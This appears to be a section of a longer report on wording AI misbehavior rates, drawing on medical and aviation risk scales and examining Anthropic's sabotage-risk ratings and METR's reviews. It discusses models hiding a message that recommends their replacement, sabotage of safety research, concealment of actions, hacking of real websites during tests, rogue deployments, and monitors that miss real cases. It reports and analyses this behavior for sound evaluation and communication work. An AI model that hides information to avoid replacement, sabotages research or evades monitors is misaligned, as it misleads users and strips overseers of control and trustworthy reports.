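"20 out of 100 patients" is a single count, so it doesn't simplify any calculation for clinicians, but it can still bring 20 violent patients to mind. An AI developer therefore has good reason to use natural frequencies when explaining how many flagged runs are false alarms, but less reason to expect that changing "1 percent" to "1 in 100" will make Model A's rate clearer.

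### Telling 1 percent from 50 percent

Much of this research measured how large or worrying a probability seemed, but writers of AI reports need to know whether people react differently to different probabilities. Of the 465 findings that Ancker and colleagues counted in the second part of their review of single probabilities, 282 were about the first question and only 14 were about the second. None of those 14 compared ways of writing a number. For instance, no study in the review had tested whether people distinguish "1 percent" from "50 percent" better than "1 in 100" from "50 in 100".

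The few relevant findings suggest that writers should keep the number and add to it. People distinguished probabilities better when they read a word with a count than when they read the word alone. In another study, labels that explained what the numbers meant also helped. A picture of affected and unaffected cases is another promising addition. It may help readers find the larger rate, and it doesn't seem to change how large each rate appears when it accompanies a count.

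For Models A and B, "1 of 100 runs" and "50 of 100 runs", each next to an icon array, would probably work well. The shared denominator makes the numbers easy to compare, and readers who skip the numbers can still see that one grid is nearly all pale and the other is half dark. "1 percent and 50 percent of runs" would work about as well as the counts.

Other choices mostly change how worried readers are. Writing a rate as "1 in X" or drawing only the dark dots could make both Model A and Model B seem more dangerous, but neither choice gives readers a better idea of how far apart the models are.

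Stories about individual cases can have a similar effect, and AI developers often publish one as a transcript. In medical studies, people thought a side effect was more likely when they read about patients who had suffered it, especially when those patients made up a larger share of the stories. If a developer prints only the transcript of the run in which Model A hid the message, the reader's only example shows misbehavior, although 99 of the 100 runs were clean. The developer could print a clean run beside it and state how many of the 100 runs resembled each.

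## Word scales for rare events in medicine and aviation

Drug regulators and aircraft engineers use word scales that split the range below 1 percent into several categories. They deal with events that recur, such as a headache after a pill or the failure of a pump, and they often need to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts mostly judge events that happen at most once, and their scales do not divide that range. Most patients badly misread the words used for drug risks, which they usually see without the kind of calculations and shared rules that engineers have for each word.

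### The European side-effect scale

The European Commission asks drug companies to sort side effects into five categories, which it set out in guidelines in 1998:

| Term | Share of patients affected | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 10% or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | 1% to under 10% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | 0.1% to under 1% |
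| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to under 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% to under 0.1% |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 0.01% |

Each boundary is a tenth of the one above it. Five equal steps of 20 percentage points would put a side effect seen in 1 in 10 patients in the same category as one seen in 1 in a million. But tenfold steps make the top category very wide, from 10 to 100 percent.

A 2009 guideline from the Commission repeats the scale and explains how companies should count side effects. They count them in patients who took the recommended dose for the recommended time, usually over a representative period such as a week, three months or a year. They normally count drowsiness and sedation as one side effect, because splitting them would make each look rarer. Voluntary reports from doctors and patients can reveal a new side effect, but companies may not use the number of these reports to choose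 its frequency category.

If a side effect appears in those reports but never occurred in a trial, the company divides 3 by the number of patients studied and uses the result as the highest plausible rate. It uses 3 because, if the side effect's true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. With no cases among 3,600 patients, the limit is 1 in 1,200, so the company must call the side effect "rare" rather than "very rare".

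This rule would be demanding for AI tests. Suppose users reported that Model C had hidden a message, although it hid none in 100 test runs. The limit would be 3 percent, so its developer would have to call the behavior "common". The Wilson interval ends slightly higher, at 3.7 percent, because it allows for error in both directions. After only 20 clean runs, the limit would be 15 percent, or "very common". The developer would need more than 30,000 clean runs to write "very rare", so it would have a good reason to test more.

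### How patients read the words

Researchers warned early that the scale misled people. In *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, Berry, Raynor and Knapp (2002) reported four studies with more than 750 participants, who greatly overestimated the risks that the scale's terms stood for. The researchers advised regulators to keep the terms out of leaflets until further research had shown how patients interpret them.

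In *Communicating risk of medication side effects* (Berry, Knapp and Raynor, 2003), nearly 500 members of the public imagined being prescribed a medicine by a doctor. Some read the probability of a side effect as a word and others as a comparable number. In the experiment that used "common" and "rare", only 7 of 180 people gave an estimate within the official range. Compared with the numbers, the words also made the side effects seem more severe and made people less willing to take the medicine.

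Later reviews confirmed the overestimation. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers*, found it across ten randomized trials. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled the estimates that non-specialists had given for each term:

| Term | Official range | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
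| Very common | 10% or more | 60% |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 59% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10% |

The averages come from different sets of studies, and a few very high guesses can raise an average a lot when the true rate is near zero. Individual estimates for "rare" ran from 0 to 80 percent. Even so, the table shows that this scale can seriously obscure the difference between small and large rates. On this scale, Model A's 1 percent is "common" and Model B's 50 percent is "very common". Readers who took the words as these participants did would think the two models misbehaved about equally often.

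People do much better when they are given a rate and asked to choose the word. In *Risk communication in clinical trials* (2010), patients in Singapore chose one of five words for each rate they saw. They most often called 1 in 5 "very common", 1 in 40 "common" and 1 in 20,000 "very rare", all of which match the official scale. For 1 in 200 and 1 in 4,000, they most often chose a word one category too frequent. Unlike these patients, someone who finds only "rare" in a leaflet has neither the rate nor the other four words for comparison.

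Berry, Holden and Bersellini (2004), in *Interpretation of recommended risk terms*, found that doctors also overestimated the risks behind the five European terms. On another scale, with six terms, doctors overestimated less than the public did, so standard terms might work better among professionals.

### Numbers beside the words

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now recommends a number with each word. Its leaflet template, the *QRD product information annotated template*, uses the wording "Common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". The template gives only one end of each range because user testing showed that people did not understand phrases such as "more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10". A patient therefore reads "up to 1 in 10" even when the company has measured a rate of 1 in 100.

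People give lower estimates of a side effect's probability when they read percentages instead of words, but their estimates are still too high. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 people taking statins, a type of heart medicine. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2 percent on average, and those who read "rare" put it at 18.0 percent. People who read the percentages instead, 2.5 and 0.04, gave average estimates of 8.1 and 2.1 percent. The more frequent side effect was about 60 times as likely as the other, but people's average estimates made it about twice as likely when they read words and four times as likely when they read percentages.

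Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, tested words and numbers together. They asked 141 Dutch cancer patients and survivors to imagine considering chemotherapy for colon cancer, and to estimate their own chance of four side effects:

| What participants read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| "Common" | 67.5% |
| "Common", with "10 out of 100" | 33.6% |
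| "Very common" | 74.9% |
| "Very common", with "40 out of 100" | 53.7% |

Participants' estimates of the two risks differed by 7 percentage points with words alone and by 20 with numbers added, while the true difference was 30. Some of the remaining error may reflect experience, since participants were estimating their own chances and most had already had fatigue, one of the four side effects.

This experiment had no group that saw only numbers. A trial of 339 people that included such a group found that adding the word raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. Peter Knapp, who led the trial, pointed out in the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) that it was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online. *Perceived risk of tamoxifen side effects* (2010) suggests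 that a word with a number may work better than a number alone for infrequent side effects. It also found that exact frequencies led to better estimates than ranges did. The evidence for printing the number is good, but the evidence on whether adding the word helps is conflicting.

Readers can treat five frequency categories as only two, even when they see the numbers. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?* surveyed 1,003 adults in England, who saw each term with its number. About 52 percent thought they were likely to get a "very common" side effect, and 45 percent thought so for a "common" one. The figures for "uncommon", "rare" and "very rare" were 8, 6 and 4 percent. Giving the same answer for these last three is reasonable, because none of those side effects is likely to happen to a particular person. But the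 45 percent who expected a "common" side effect were mistaken, because at least 9 in 10 patients do not get it.

In a more recent trial, wording strongly affected whether people expected a side effect. Webster and Rubin (2020), in *The effect of positively framing side-effect risk in two different formats*, gave 1,067 people in England a leaflet for an invented antibiotic. The standard version listed diarrhea as "very common (more than 1 in 10 people are affected)", and another listed it as "uncommon (8 in 10 people are not affected)". About 35 percent of those who read the standard leaflet thought they were likely to get diarrhea, compared with 8 percent of those who read the other, even though "8 in 10" implies a rate of 20 percent.

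The reworded leaflet did not give people a more accurate idea of the rates than the standard one. The rewording changed both the word and the framing, so the trial can't separate their effects. An AI developer could use the same technique to make a misbehavior rate of 20 percent sound minor.

Yang and colleagues searched for studies up to July 2026, and the newest they included dates from 2024. None showed that better leaflets had reduced medication errors or harm to patients.

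### Failure categories in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a scale with even lower rates when it certifies large airplanes. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, each term has a plain meaning, a range of probabilities per flight hour, and a limit on how bad the failure's effects may be:

| Term | Plain meaning | Probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
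|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Will happen at least once in the life of each airplane | About 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew |
| Remote | Will not happen to each airplane, but may happen several times across a number of them | About 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Major, such as passengers in distress, possibly with injuries |
| Extremely remote | May happen a few times in the life of all airplanes of that type | About 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million | Hazardous, such as a small number of deaths |
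| Extremely improbable | Will not happen in the life of all airplanes of that type | About 1 in 1 billion or less | Catastrophic, meaning several deaths and usually the loss of the airplane |

The aviation scale ties each word to a probability per flight hour. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 airplanes of one type and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 50 million. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour would happen about 500 times, or once for every two airplanes. At 1 in 10 million, it would happen about five times in the whole fleet. At 1 in 1 billion, the chance of it happening even once would be about 5 percent.

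Engineers therefore don't have to guess what "remote" means. On the US intelligence scale the same word means 1 to 5 percent, which is at least 1,000 times the FAA's upper limit, although the intelligence figure is for a single event and the FAA's is for an hour of flight. In aviation too, the words came before the numbers. The FAA's original circular of 1982 assigned numerical values to terms already in the regulation.

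The calculation assumes that the airline operates and maintains the airplane according to approved procedures. Manufacturers must justify their data, methods and other assumptions, and approval requires more than a low calculated probability. For example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe normally requires several failures together. Showing a rate as low as 1 in 1 billion flight hours by counting would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, but engineers can support that figure by combining the failure rates of individual parts. If two parts fail independently, each in 1 of 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers must also check for a common cause that could disable both.

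The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from this scheme because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, manufacturers may rely on a controlled development process, with stricter checks where a malfunction could do more harm.

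### The medical scale applied to AI

The medical scale separates misbehavior rates that the climate scale puts together:

| Misbehavior rate | Cases in 100,000 runs | Medical term | Narrowest main climate term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | Very common | About as likely as not |
| 1% | 1,000 | Common | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.1% | 100 | Uncommon | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.001% | 1 | Very rare | Exceptionally unlikely |

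On the medical scale, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent in Gray Swan's cheating test is "uncommon", while Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1 percent is "common". The scale is much less useful for high rates, because Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 18.6 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 percent, would both be "very common".

Model A's 1 percent is "common" on the drug scale and "exceptionally unlikely" on the climate scale, at the edge of the category in both cases. Each term suits its field. If a million people take a drug, a 1 percent side effect will affect about 10,000 of them, and doctors will see it often. A climate scientist who gives an ice sheet a 1 percent chance of collapsing is describing a single event that will probably not happen. An AI model's misbehavior can be described either way, since it may be unlikely in the next use but will keep happening across many uses. A developer that reported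 only the word, without the number, could choose the scale that made its model look better.

### Units, conditions and severity

AI developers have no agreed unit of exposure like the patient or the flight hour. Suppose 1 in 10,000 emails recommends replacing the assistant, and Model A hides 1 percent of those independently of one another. Its medical term depends on what the developer counts:

| Unit | Share affected | Medical term |
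|---|---|---|
| Messages that recommend replacing the assistant | 1% | Common |
| All emails | 0.0001% | Very rare |
| Companies that receive a million emails a year | 63% | Very common |

The same thing happens with real results. Harassing content from GPT-5.4 would be "very common" on OpenAI's challenging prompts, where the rate is 21 percent, but "rare" in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, where it appears in 0.063 percent of replies. Developers could all report a rate per opportunity to misbehave, but they would first have to agree on what counts as an opportunity.

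Conditions of use are also less stable for AI. A pill contains the same dose in every box, and airlines follow approved maintenance procedures. But AI developers update their models' instructions after release, customers add their own instructions and tools, and some users deliberately look for inputs that make a model misbehave. A term based on last month's tests may therefore no longer be correct. Multiplying small probabilities, as aviation does, is also risky for AI, because a model and a second copy that monitors it could share the same weakness and fail together.

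AI developers could more easily borrow the practice of pairing rates with severity. Before testing, a developer could set a limit of 1 in 100 for deleting a temporary file and 1 in 1,000 for hiding a message from a user. It could then report that Model A "hid the message in 1 of 100 runs, ten times our limit". Readers could compare the rate with a limit that the developer had not chosen to suit the result. People would still disagree about the limits, partly because a hidden message might cost one company nothing and another a great deal.

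For the most serious harms, the FAA's treatment of evacuation equipment is a better precedent than its limit of 1 in 1 billion. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, as engineers can for the failure of two pumps. A regulator could instead require specific safeguards and test whether they work.

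## How AI risk reports word their judgments, and the dispute over numbers

With safeguards in place, a developer still has to judge how much risk remains. It can't measure that risk by counting AI catastrophes, so it usually gives a risk rating, an overall judgment in words such as "very low". Anthropic published four ratings of one kind of risk between October 2025 and August 2026, none with a probability.

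The risk is that a model will use its access inside an organization, such as an AI company or a government, to do something on its own that makes a later disaster more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research might secretly alter the results so that the company trusts a dangerous future model. Anthropic first called this sabotage and later "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

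| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The ratings suggest that the risk rose over these ten months, but they don't show by how much.

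### Three versions of "very low"

Anthropic (2025) gave no number in its October 2025 pilot report, explaining that it did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to reach a consensus on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk".

The company used several phrases for the same judgment. In the October report, it called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" in the summary and "very low but not negligible" in the introduction, where it also wrote that the models "do not pose a significant risk". In the announcement, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote "not fully negligible". The lack of "completely" in the February rating probably doesn't mean that the risk had grown, since the October report had already used both versions.

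METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, reviewed the pilot report before publication but could not make the phrase "very low but not negligible" much clearer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains the phrase by quoting Anthropic's sentence about "a significant risk", a term that is also undefined.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates four kinds of risk in a table. It rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that individuals or small groups will use a model to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from new types of weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The wording suggests that automated research poses the least risk, but the table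 doesn't define its terms. Just below the table, Anthropic summarizes all four risks as "low", which omits these distinctions.

The only percentage that accompanies the sabotage assessment is in a footnote, where Anthropic explains that it is concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50 percent or more. This figure describes how much harm successful sabotage could do, but it is easy to misread as the likelihood of sabotage. The increase is also relative, so a 50 percent increase would raise a 2 percent chance of catastrophe to 3 percent.

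The third rating, in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), adds the comparison "higher than for previous models." Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also as much more capable than earlier models and more often left to work on its own. The comparison gives the direction of the change in risk but not its size. It would be true whether the risk had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 90,000 or to 1 in 1,000.

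What the rating covered also changed. In October and February, Anthropic rated the risk of contributing to "catastrophic" outcomes, but in April it changed this to "significantly harmful" outcomes, which could include lesser disasters. The February report counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April report excluded "honest mistakes". The first change could raise the rating and the second could lower it, so readers can't treat the ratings as repeated measurements of the same risk.

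### Multiplying words

For its April rating, Anthropic separately assessed how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. This division is sensible because the first question needs evidence from alignment tests and the second needs evidence from tests of the monitoring system.

Numerical estimates are easy to combine. If the chance of an attempt is 1 percent and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 10 percent, multiplying them gives a 0.1 percent chance of a successful attempt. Verbal estimates can be multiplied only if each term has a defined range, and even then the result can be vague. On the US intelligence scale, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, so if an attempt and its success were both "unlikely", the chance of a successful attempt could be anywhere from 4 to about 20 percent.

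The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into many more claims and grades them with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One claim is that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" to have escaped the company's notice. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Anthropic judges that two make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

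Four weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reviewer begins with even odds that a model has a hidden problem, and each piece of evidence cuts the odds to a third of what they were. After four pieces, the odds are 1 to 81, or about a 1 percent chance. But if all four depend on the same assumption and it is wrong, they could all fail.

Anthropic's lines of evidence share the assumption that its models are not good at hiding misbehavior from the company. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic combined the judgments "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" into "very unlikely", but a reader can't tell from these words how far it allowed for the shared assumption.

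### From "very low" to "low"

The August report raised the overall rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But according to passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating, and chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

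The change could therefore mean either that the risk has become more likely or that the evidence that it is very unlikely has become less reliable. Intelligence analysts call these likelihood and confidence, and US rules require them to put the two in separate sentences, but Anthropic used one word for both. Axios used "risks rising" in its headline, which is a natural reading of the new rating but suggests more than Anthropic's explanation does.

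Anthropic had previously stated the level of risk separately from its confidence in that assessment. In October 2025, it rated the risk as very low and added that it was "reasonably confident" in that assessment. In February, it wrote "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" about new types of weapons. In August, it could have written: "Our arguments still point to a very low risk. We have less confidence in them than before because of recent cybersecurity incidents."

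There is a good argument for raising the rating anyway. When a probability is close to zero, it has far more room to be too low than too high, so doubts about the evidence should usually push the estimate up. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they are flawed. With a 10 percent chance that they are flawed, the overall risk is:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900

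If an incident raises the chance of a flaw to 20 percent, the overall risk becomes:

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00208, or about 1 in 480

The risk has nearly doubled, although the arguments themselves still support 1 in 10,000. A company would then be right to raise its rating, but readers would need to know why, because better evidence could lower the rating again without any change to the model.

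Thezvi agreed that the rating should be at least "low" but rejected Anthropic's view that the arguments could still support "very low". Anthropic itself claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone tampering with the training data, is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it can't be "very low" either. Anthropic may have used "low" more loosely there, to mean low enough to set aside. If it had given numbers, readers could have checked whether the total was consistent with its parts.

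Thezvi was inclined to call the overall risk "medium", while acknowledging that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. This makes it hard to tell how much he and Anthropic disagree. He might think the risk is 100 times as high as Anthropic does, or he might assign it the same probability but find that less acceptable.

### Where reviewers agreed and disagreed

METR has accepted some of Anthropic's ratings and questioned others. In its March 2026 review of a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the rating "very low but not negligible". But it considered several of the supporting claims weak, and based its agreement partly on the fact that people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

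That record is useful evidence against frequent sabotage but much weaker evidence about a rare catastrophe. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year would almost certainly not cause one in its first few weeks. Sabotage of safety research might also go unnoticed for months.

METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had rated as "very low" the risk that AI models could speed up technical progress, especially in AI itself, beyond what people can manage. In its updated review, METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion", and found significant problems with the rigor of the argument. A reviewer can object to the evidence for a rating without believing that the true risk is higher. If Anthropic had given both a likelihood and a confidence level, METR could have disputed only the confidence level.

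METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the same section of the August report. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a result of automated research.

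The disagreement about the threshold is easier to follow than one about "low" and "very low", because both sides can estimate how much faster progress has become and compare the result with a factor of two. They may still measure the speedup differently.

Anthropic has also revised a rating after the fact. In August, it reported that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for some of its contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the gap lasted 11 months and covered 133 million exchanges. According to thezvi, Anthropic now rates the weapons risk in February as "low" instead of "very low". The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but without numbers, readers can't tell how far off the original judgment was. A change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 would be minor, while a change to 1 in 100 would give reason to doubt the other ratings too.

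### "Plausibly"

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies. It focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developers' knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the main finding was that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make one highly robust.

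Readers learn more about severity from this sentence than they would from a single rating, because it distinguishes a small rogue deployment from one that would be hard to shut down. They learn much less about likelihood from "plausibly", which, like Sherman Kent's "possible", means that the reviewers could not rule something out. A reader could take it to mean a probability of 0.01 percent or 1 percent, which is 100 times higher.

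The vagueness matters less if the question is whether agents can start a rogue deployment. "Means" and "opportunity" are mostly about ability and access, where a yes-or-no answer is often enough. "Motive" is closer to propensity, so a reader would also want to know how often agents act on it.

### The case against a number

Some people who work on AI risk give numbers. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a personal estimate by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) gave the same estimate in a photo caption and added that it covered the next decade. But the caption has AI killing "humans" instead of "all humans", which is a much less extreme event, and a precise number is of little use if the event it describes changes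 between articles.

Hubinger had also been an internal reviewer of the October 2025 pilot report, which called the risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low". The two judgments are compatible because the pilot report covered models from the summer of 2025, while Hubinger's estimate covers everything that AI might do over ten years. Small risks also add up across models. If developers released 100 models in a decade, and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. Later models will also be more capable than Claude Opus 4, so each could pose a much higher risk.

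The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against using such estimates in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters have neither for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only personal judgment. They also argued that nobody can check how well a forecaster judges such rare events. They worried that policymakers would give the numbers more authority than they deserve, and preferred policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

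Their point about checking forecasts is hard to answer. Friedman and colleagues could show that rounding made tournament forecasts less accurate only because they knew how hundreds of questions had turned out. If one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 0.01 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, a year without a catastrophe will provide little evidence about which estimate was better. The tournament results are therefore weak evidence that experts can make fine distinctions between probabilities of extinction.

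### The case for a number anyway

A verbal rating such as "very low" is also a personal judgment, and it can influence policy as much as a number can. In February, Anthropic relied on its ratings when it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test requires at least a rough estimate of the expected harm. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, a 0.01 percent chance would mean 800,000 deaths on average, while a 1 percent chance would mean 80 million. A company that can't say which of these is closer to its view has not told readers how it weighed the harm.

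Developers could also adopt the climate scientists' scale, as some researchers have proposed. Its ranges would publicly define Anthropic's terms, but its lowest category, 0 to 1 percent, covers both of those estimates. The climate panel's rule also allows a likelihood only when confidence is at least high, so Anthropic would probably have had to omit the likelihood in August and describe only its evidence and how far its experts agreed. That would answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but readers would know even less about how large the company thought the risk was.

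A range is a better compromise when experts can't agree. Anthropic explained in October 2025 that it had no consensus on a precise estimate, but it could have published the disagreement. For example, a report could state: "We asked ten of our researchers for the probability that this model will contribute to a catastrophe in the next year. Their answers ran from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 200, and half were below 1 in 10,000. These are personal judgments, not measurements." Readers would be unlikely to mistake that for a precise figure. It would also show whether colleagues who all approved "very low" meant similar probabilities by it. Kent's board members had different probabilities in mind when they approved "a serious possibility".

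If a report published a range of estimates, journalists would probably quote the highest one, as they did with the "up to 96%" rate in the 2025 blackmail test. Researchers who expected this might give lower estimates than they believed. A company with a financial interest in a low rating could also choose whom to ask, so the range would be more credible if outside reviewers gave estimates too.

### Rates that developers can count

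The argument that nobody has a basis for a number applies to catastrophes, but risk reports sometimes also use words for behavior that developers have already observed and can count. In October 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might take clearly misaligned actions "in rare isolated contexts". In the overview of its April report, it wrote that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had actively hidden what they were doing "in rare cases". Patients who see "rare" without a number greatly overestimate the risk of a side effect, and readers of these reports may make the same mistake.

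Thezvi describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, or about 1 incident per 47,000 opportunities. The rate is low, but the incidents would matter a great deal to the websites' owners. Readers need both figures to understand what happened, because "very rare" would hide the incidents, while "AI models hacked real websites" would leave out how often the models had the opportunity and did not take it.

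Anthropic found the incidents counted in this rate only when it went back over its records, so it may have missed others. The rate also comes from tests, so it does not measure how often incidents occur in deployment or the probability of a catastrophe.

Rates from monitoring may also need correcting. Anthropic has AI models check much of its internal use and pass suspicious cases through a second filter before people look at them. According to thezvi, the second filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases. If monitoring missed the same share in actual use, the true number of cases would be more than double the number that reached a person. A developer could correct the reported count for these missed cases, as testers do for an imperfect judge.

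Developers also need to record the number of opportunities for misbehavior, as well as the incidents. Otherwise their reports will lack a denominator, as did the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A developer with both numbers can print a rate such as "3 in 141,006" beside its overall rating, so readers can see which is a measurement and which is a judgment.

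## A report on two rates, worked through

Anyone publishing an overall rating together with measured rates can start from official guidance on reporting AI tests. That guidance mostly covers which facts to disclose and includes much less about how to help readers understand them.

### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant document is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post from Canada's innovation department (ISED) for an international network of government AI institutes. ISED asks evaluators to report the test's purpose, the kind of use it represents, how they measured the behavior, the model version and settings, and any ties they have to the model's developer. It also wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74 to 89 percent, which matches the Wilson formula.

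ISED also asks evaluators to make clear whether a result comes from a single attempt or from hundreds of attempts to get a particular answer. Otherwise, readers could confuse Model A's 1 percent misbehavior rate per run with its 63 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in 100 runs.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing a result beyond its intended scope. ISED refers evaluators to a report template from NIST's AI center but adds that templates must stay flexible.

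None of this guidance was written mainly for misbehavior rates. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) does not cover propensity evaluations or how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced another draft in November, covers how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

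Lay readers get little attention either. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the main audience for AI 800-2 is technical staff. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a group that works on AI safety standards, criticizes the draft for this and requests advice on writing for people who may not understand confidence intervals. ISED expects policymakers and consumers to use test results. It suggests giving the public less detail than trusted organizations, but the purpose is to keep dangerous information from spreading, not to make a rate easier to understand. An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still publish a report that leaves readers treating one percent and fifty percent as the same.

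Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, pay more attention to such readers. They built an online tool that collects published test results and shows them in a research mode or a plain-language summary mode. The summary describes what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. It explains the score with a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher", which tells readers the direction of the scale but not whether 1 percent is a lot.

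The tool also shows how far current reports fall short of the official guidance. Of about 50,000 results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

### A specimen report

Suppose an outside tester runs the email scenario 200 times with each model. Model A hides the message in 2 runs and Model B in 100, so their rates are still 1 and 50 percent. The report quoted in pieces below is invented, as are all its results. It begins with a headline:

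> **In a test, Model B hid a message recommending its replacement half the time, and Model A 1 percent of the time**

The headline includes both rates and the main condition because news stories tend to repeat what a press release emphasizes. The opening paragraph adds the counts:

> Model A almost always passed the message on to its user, but hid it in 2 of 200 runs (1 percent). Model B hid it about half the time, in 100 of 200 runs (50 percent).

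The phrases "almost always" and "about half the time" give readers different impressions to remember. Each phrase has its number beside it because few people look up definitions elsewhere. Both counts are out of 200 because people compare rates more reliably when the denominator is the same.

The conditions come next:

Each model worked as an email assistant in a simulated company. One incoming message recommended replacing the assistant with a competitor's product, and nobody asked the assistant to hide anything. We counted the message as hidden if the assistant's daily summary did not mention it. We wrote 12 versions of this scenario, chose the one in which Model B hid the message most often, and then ran that version 200 more times with each model. A language model scored the runs, and people checked every score. Model A's developer paid for the test.

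Readers need to know about the 12 versions because searching for bad cases can raise a rate. Here the search also makes the comparison less fair to Model B, since a different version might have led Model A to misbehave more often. People checked the scores because a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of clean runs would add about two false cases to Model A's two real ones.

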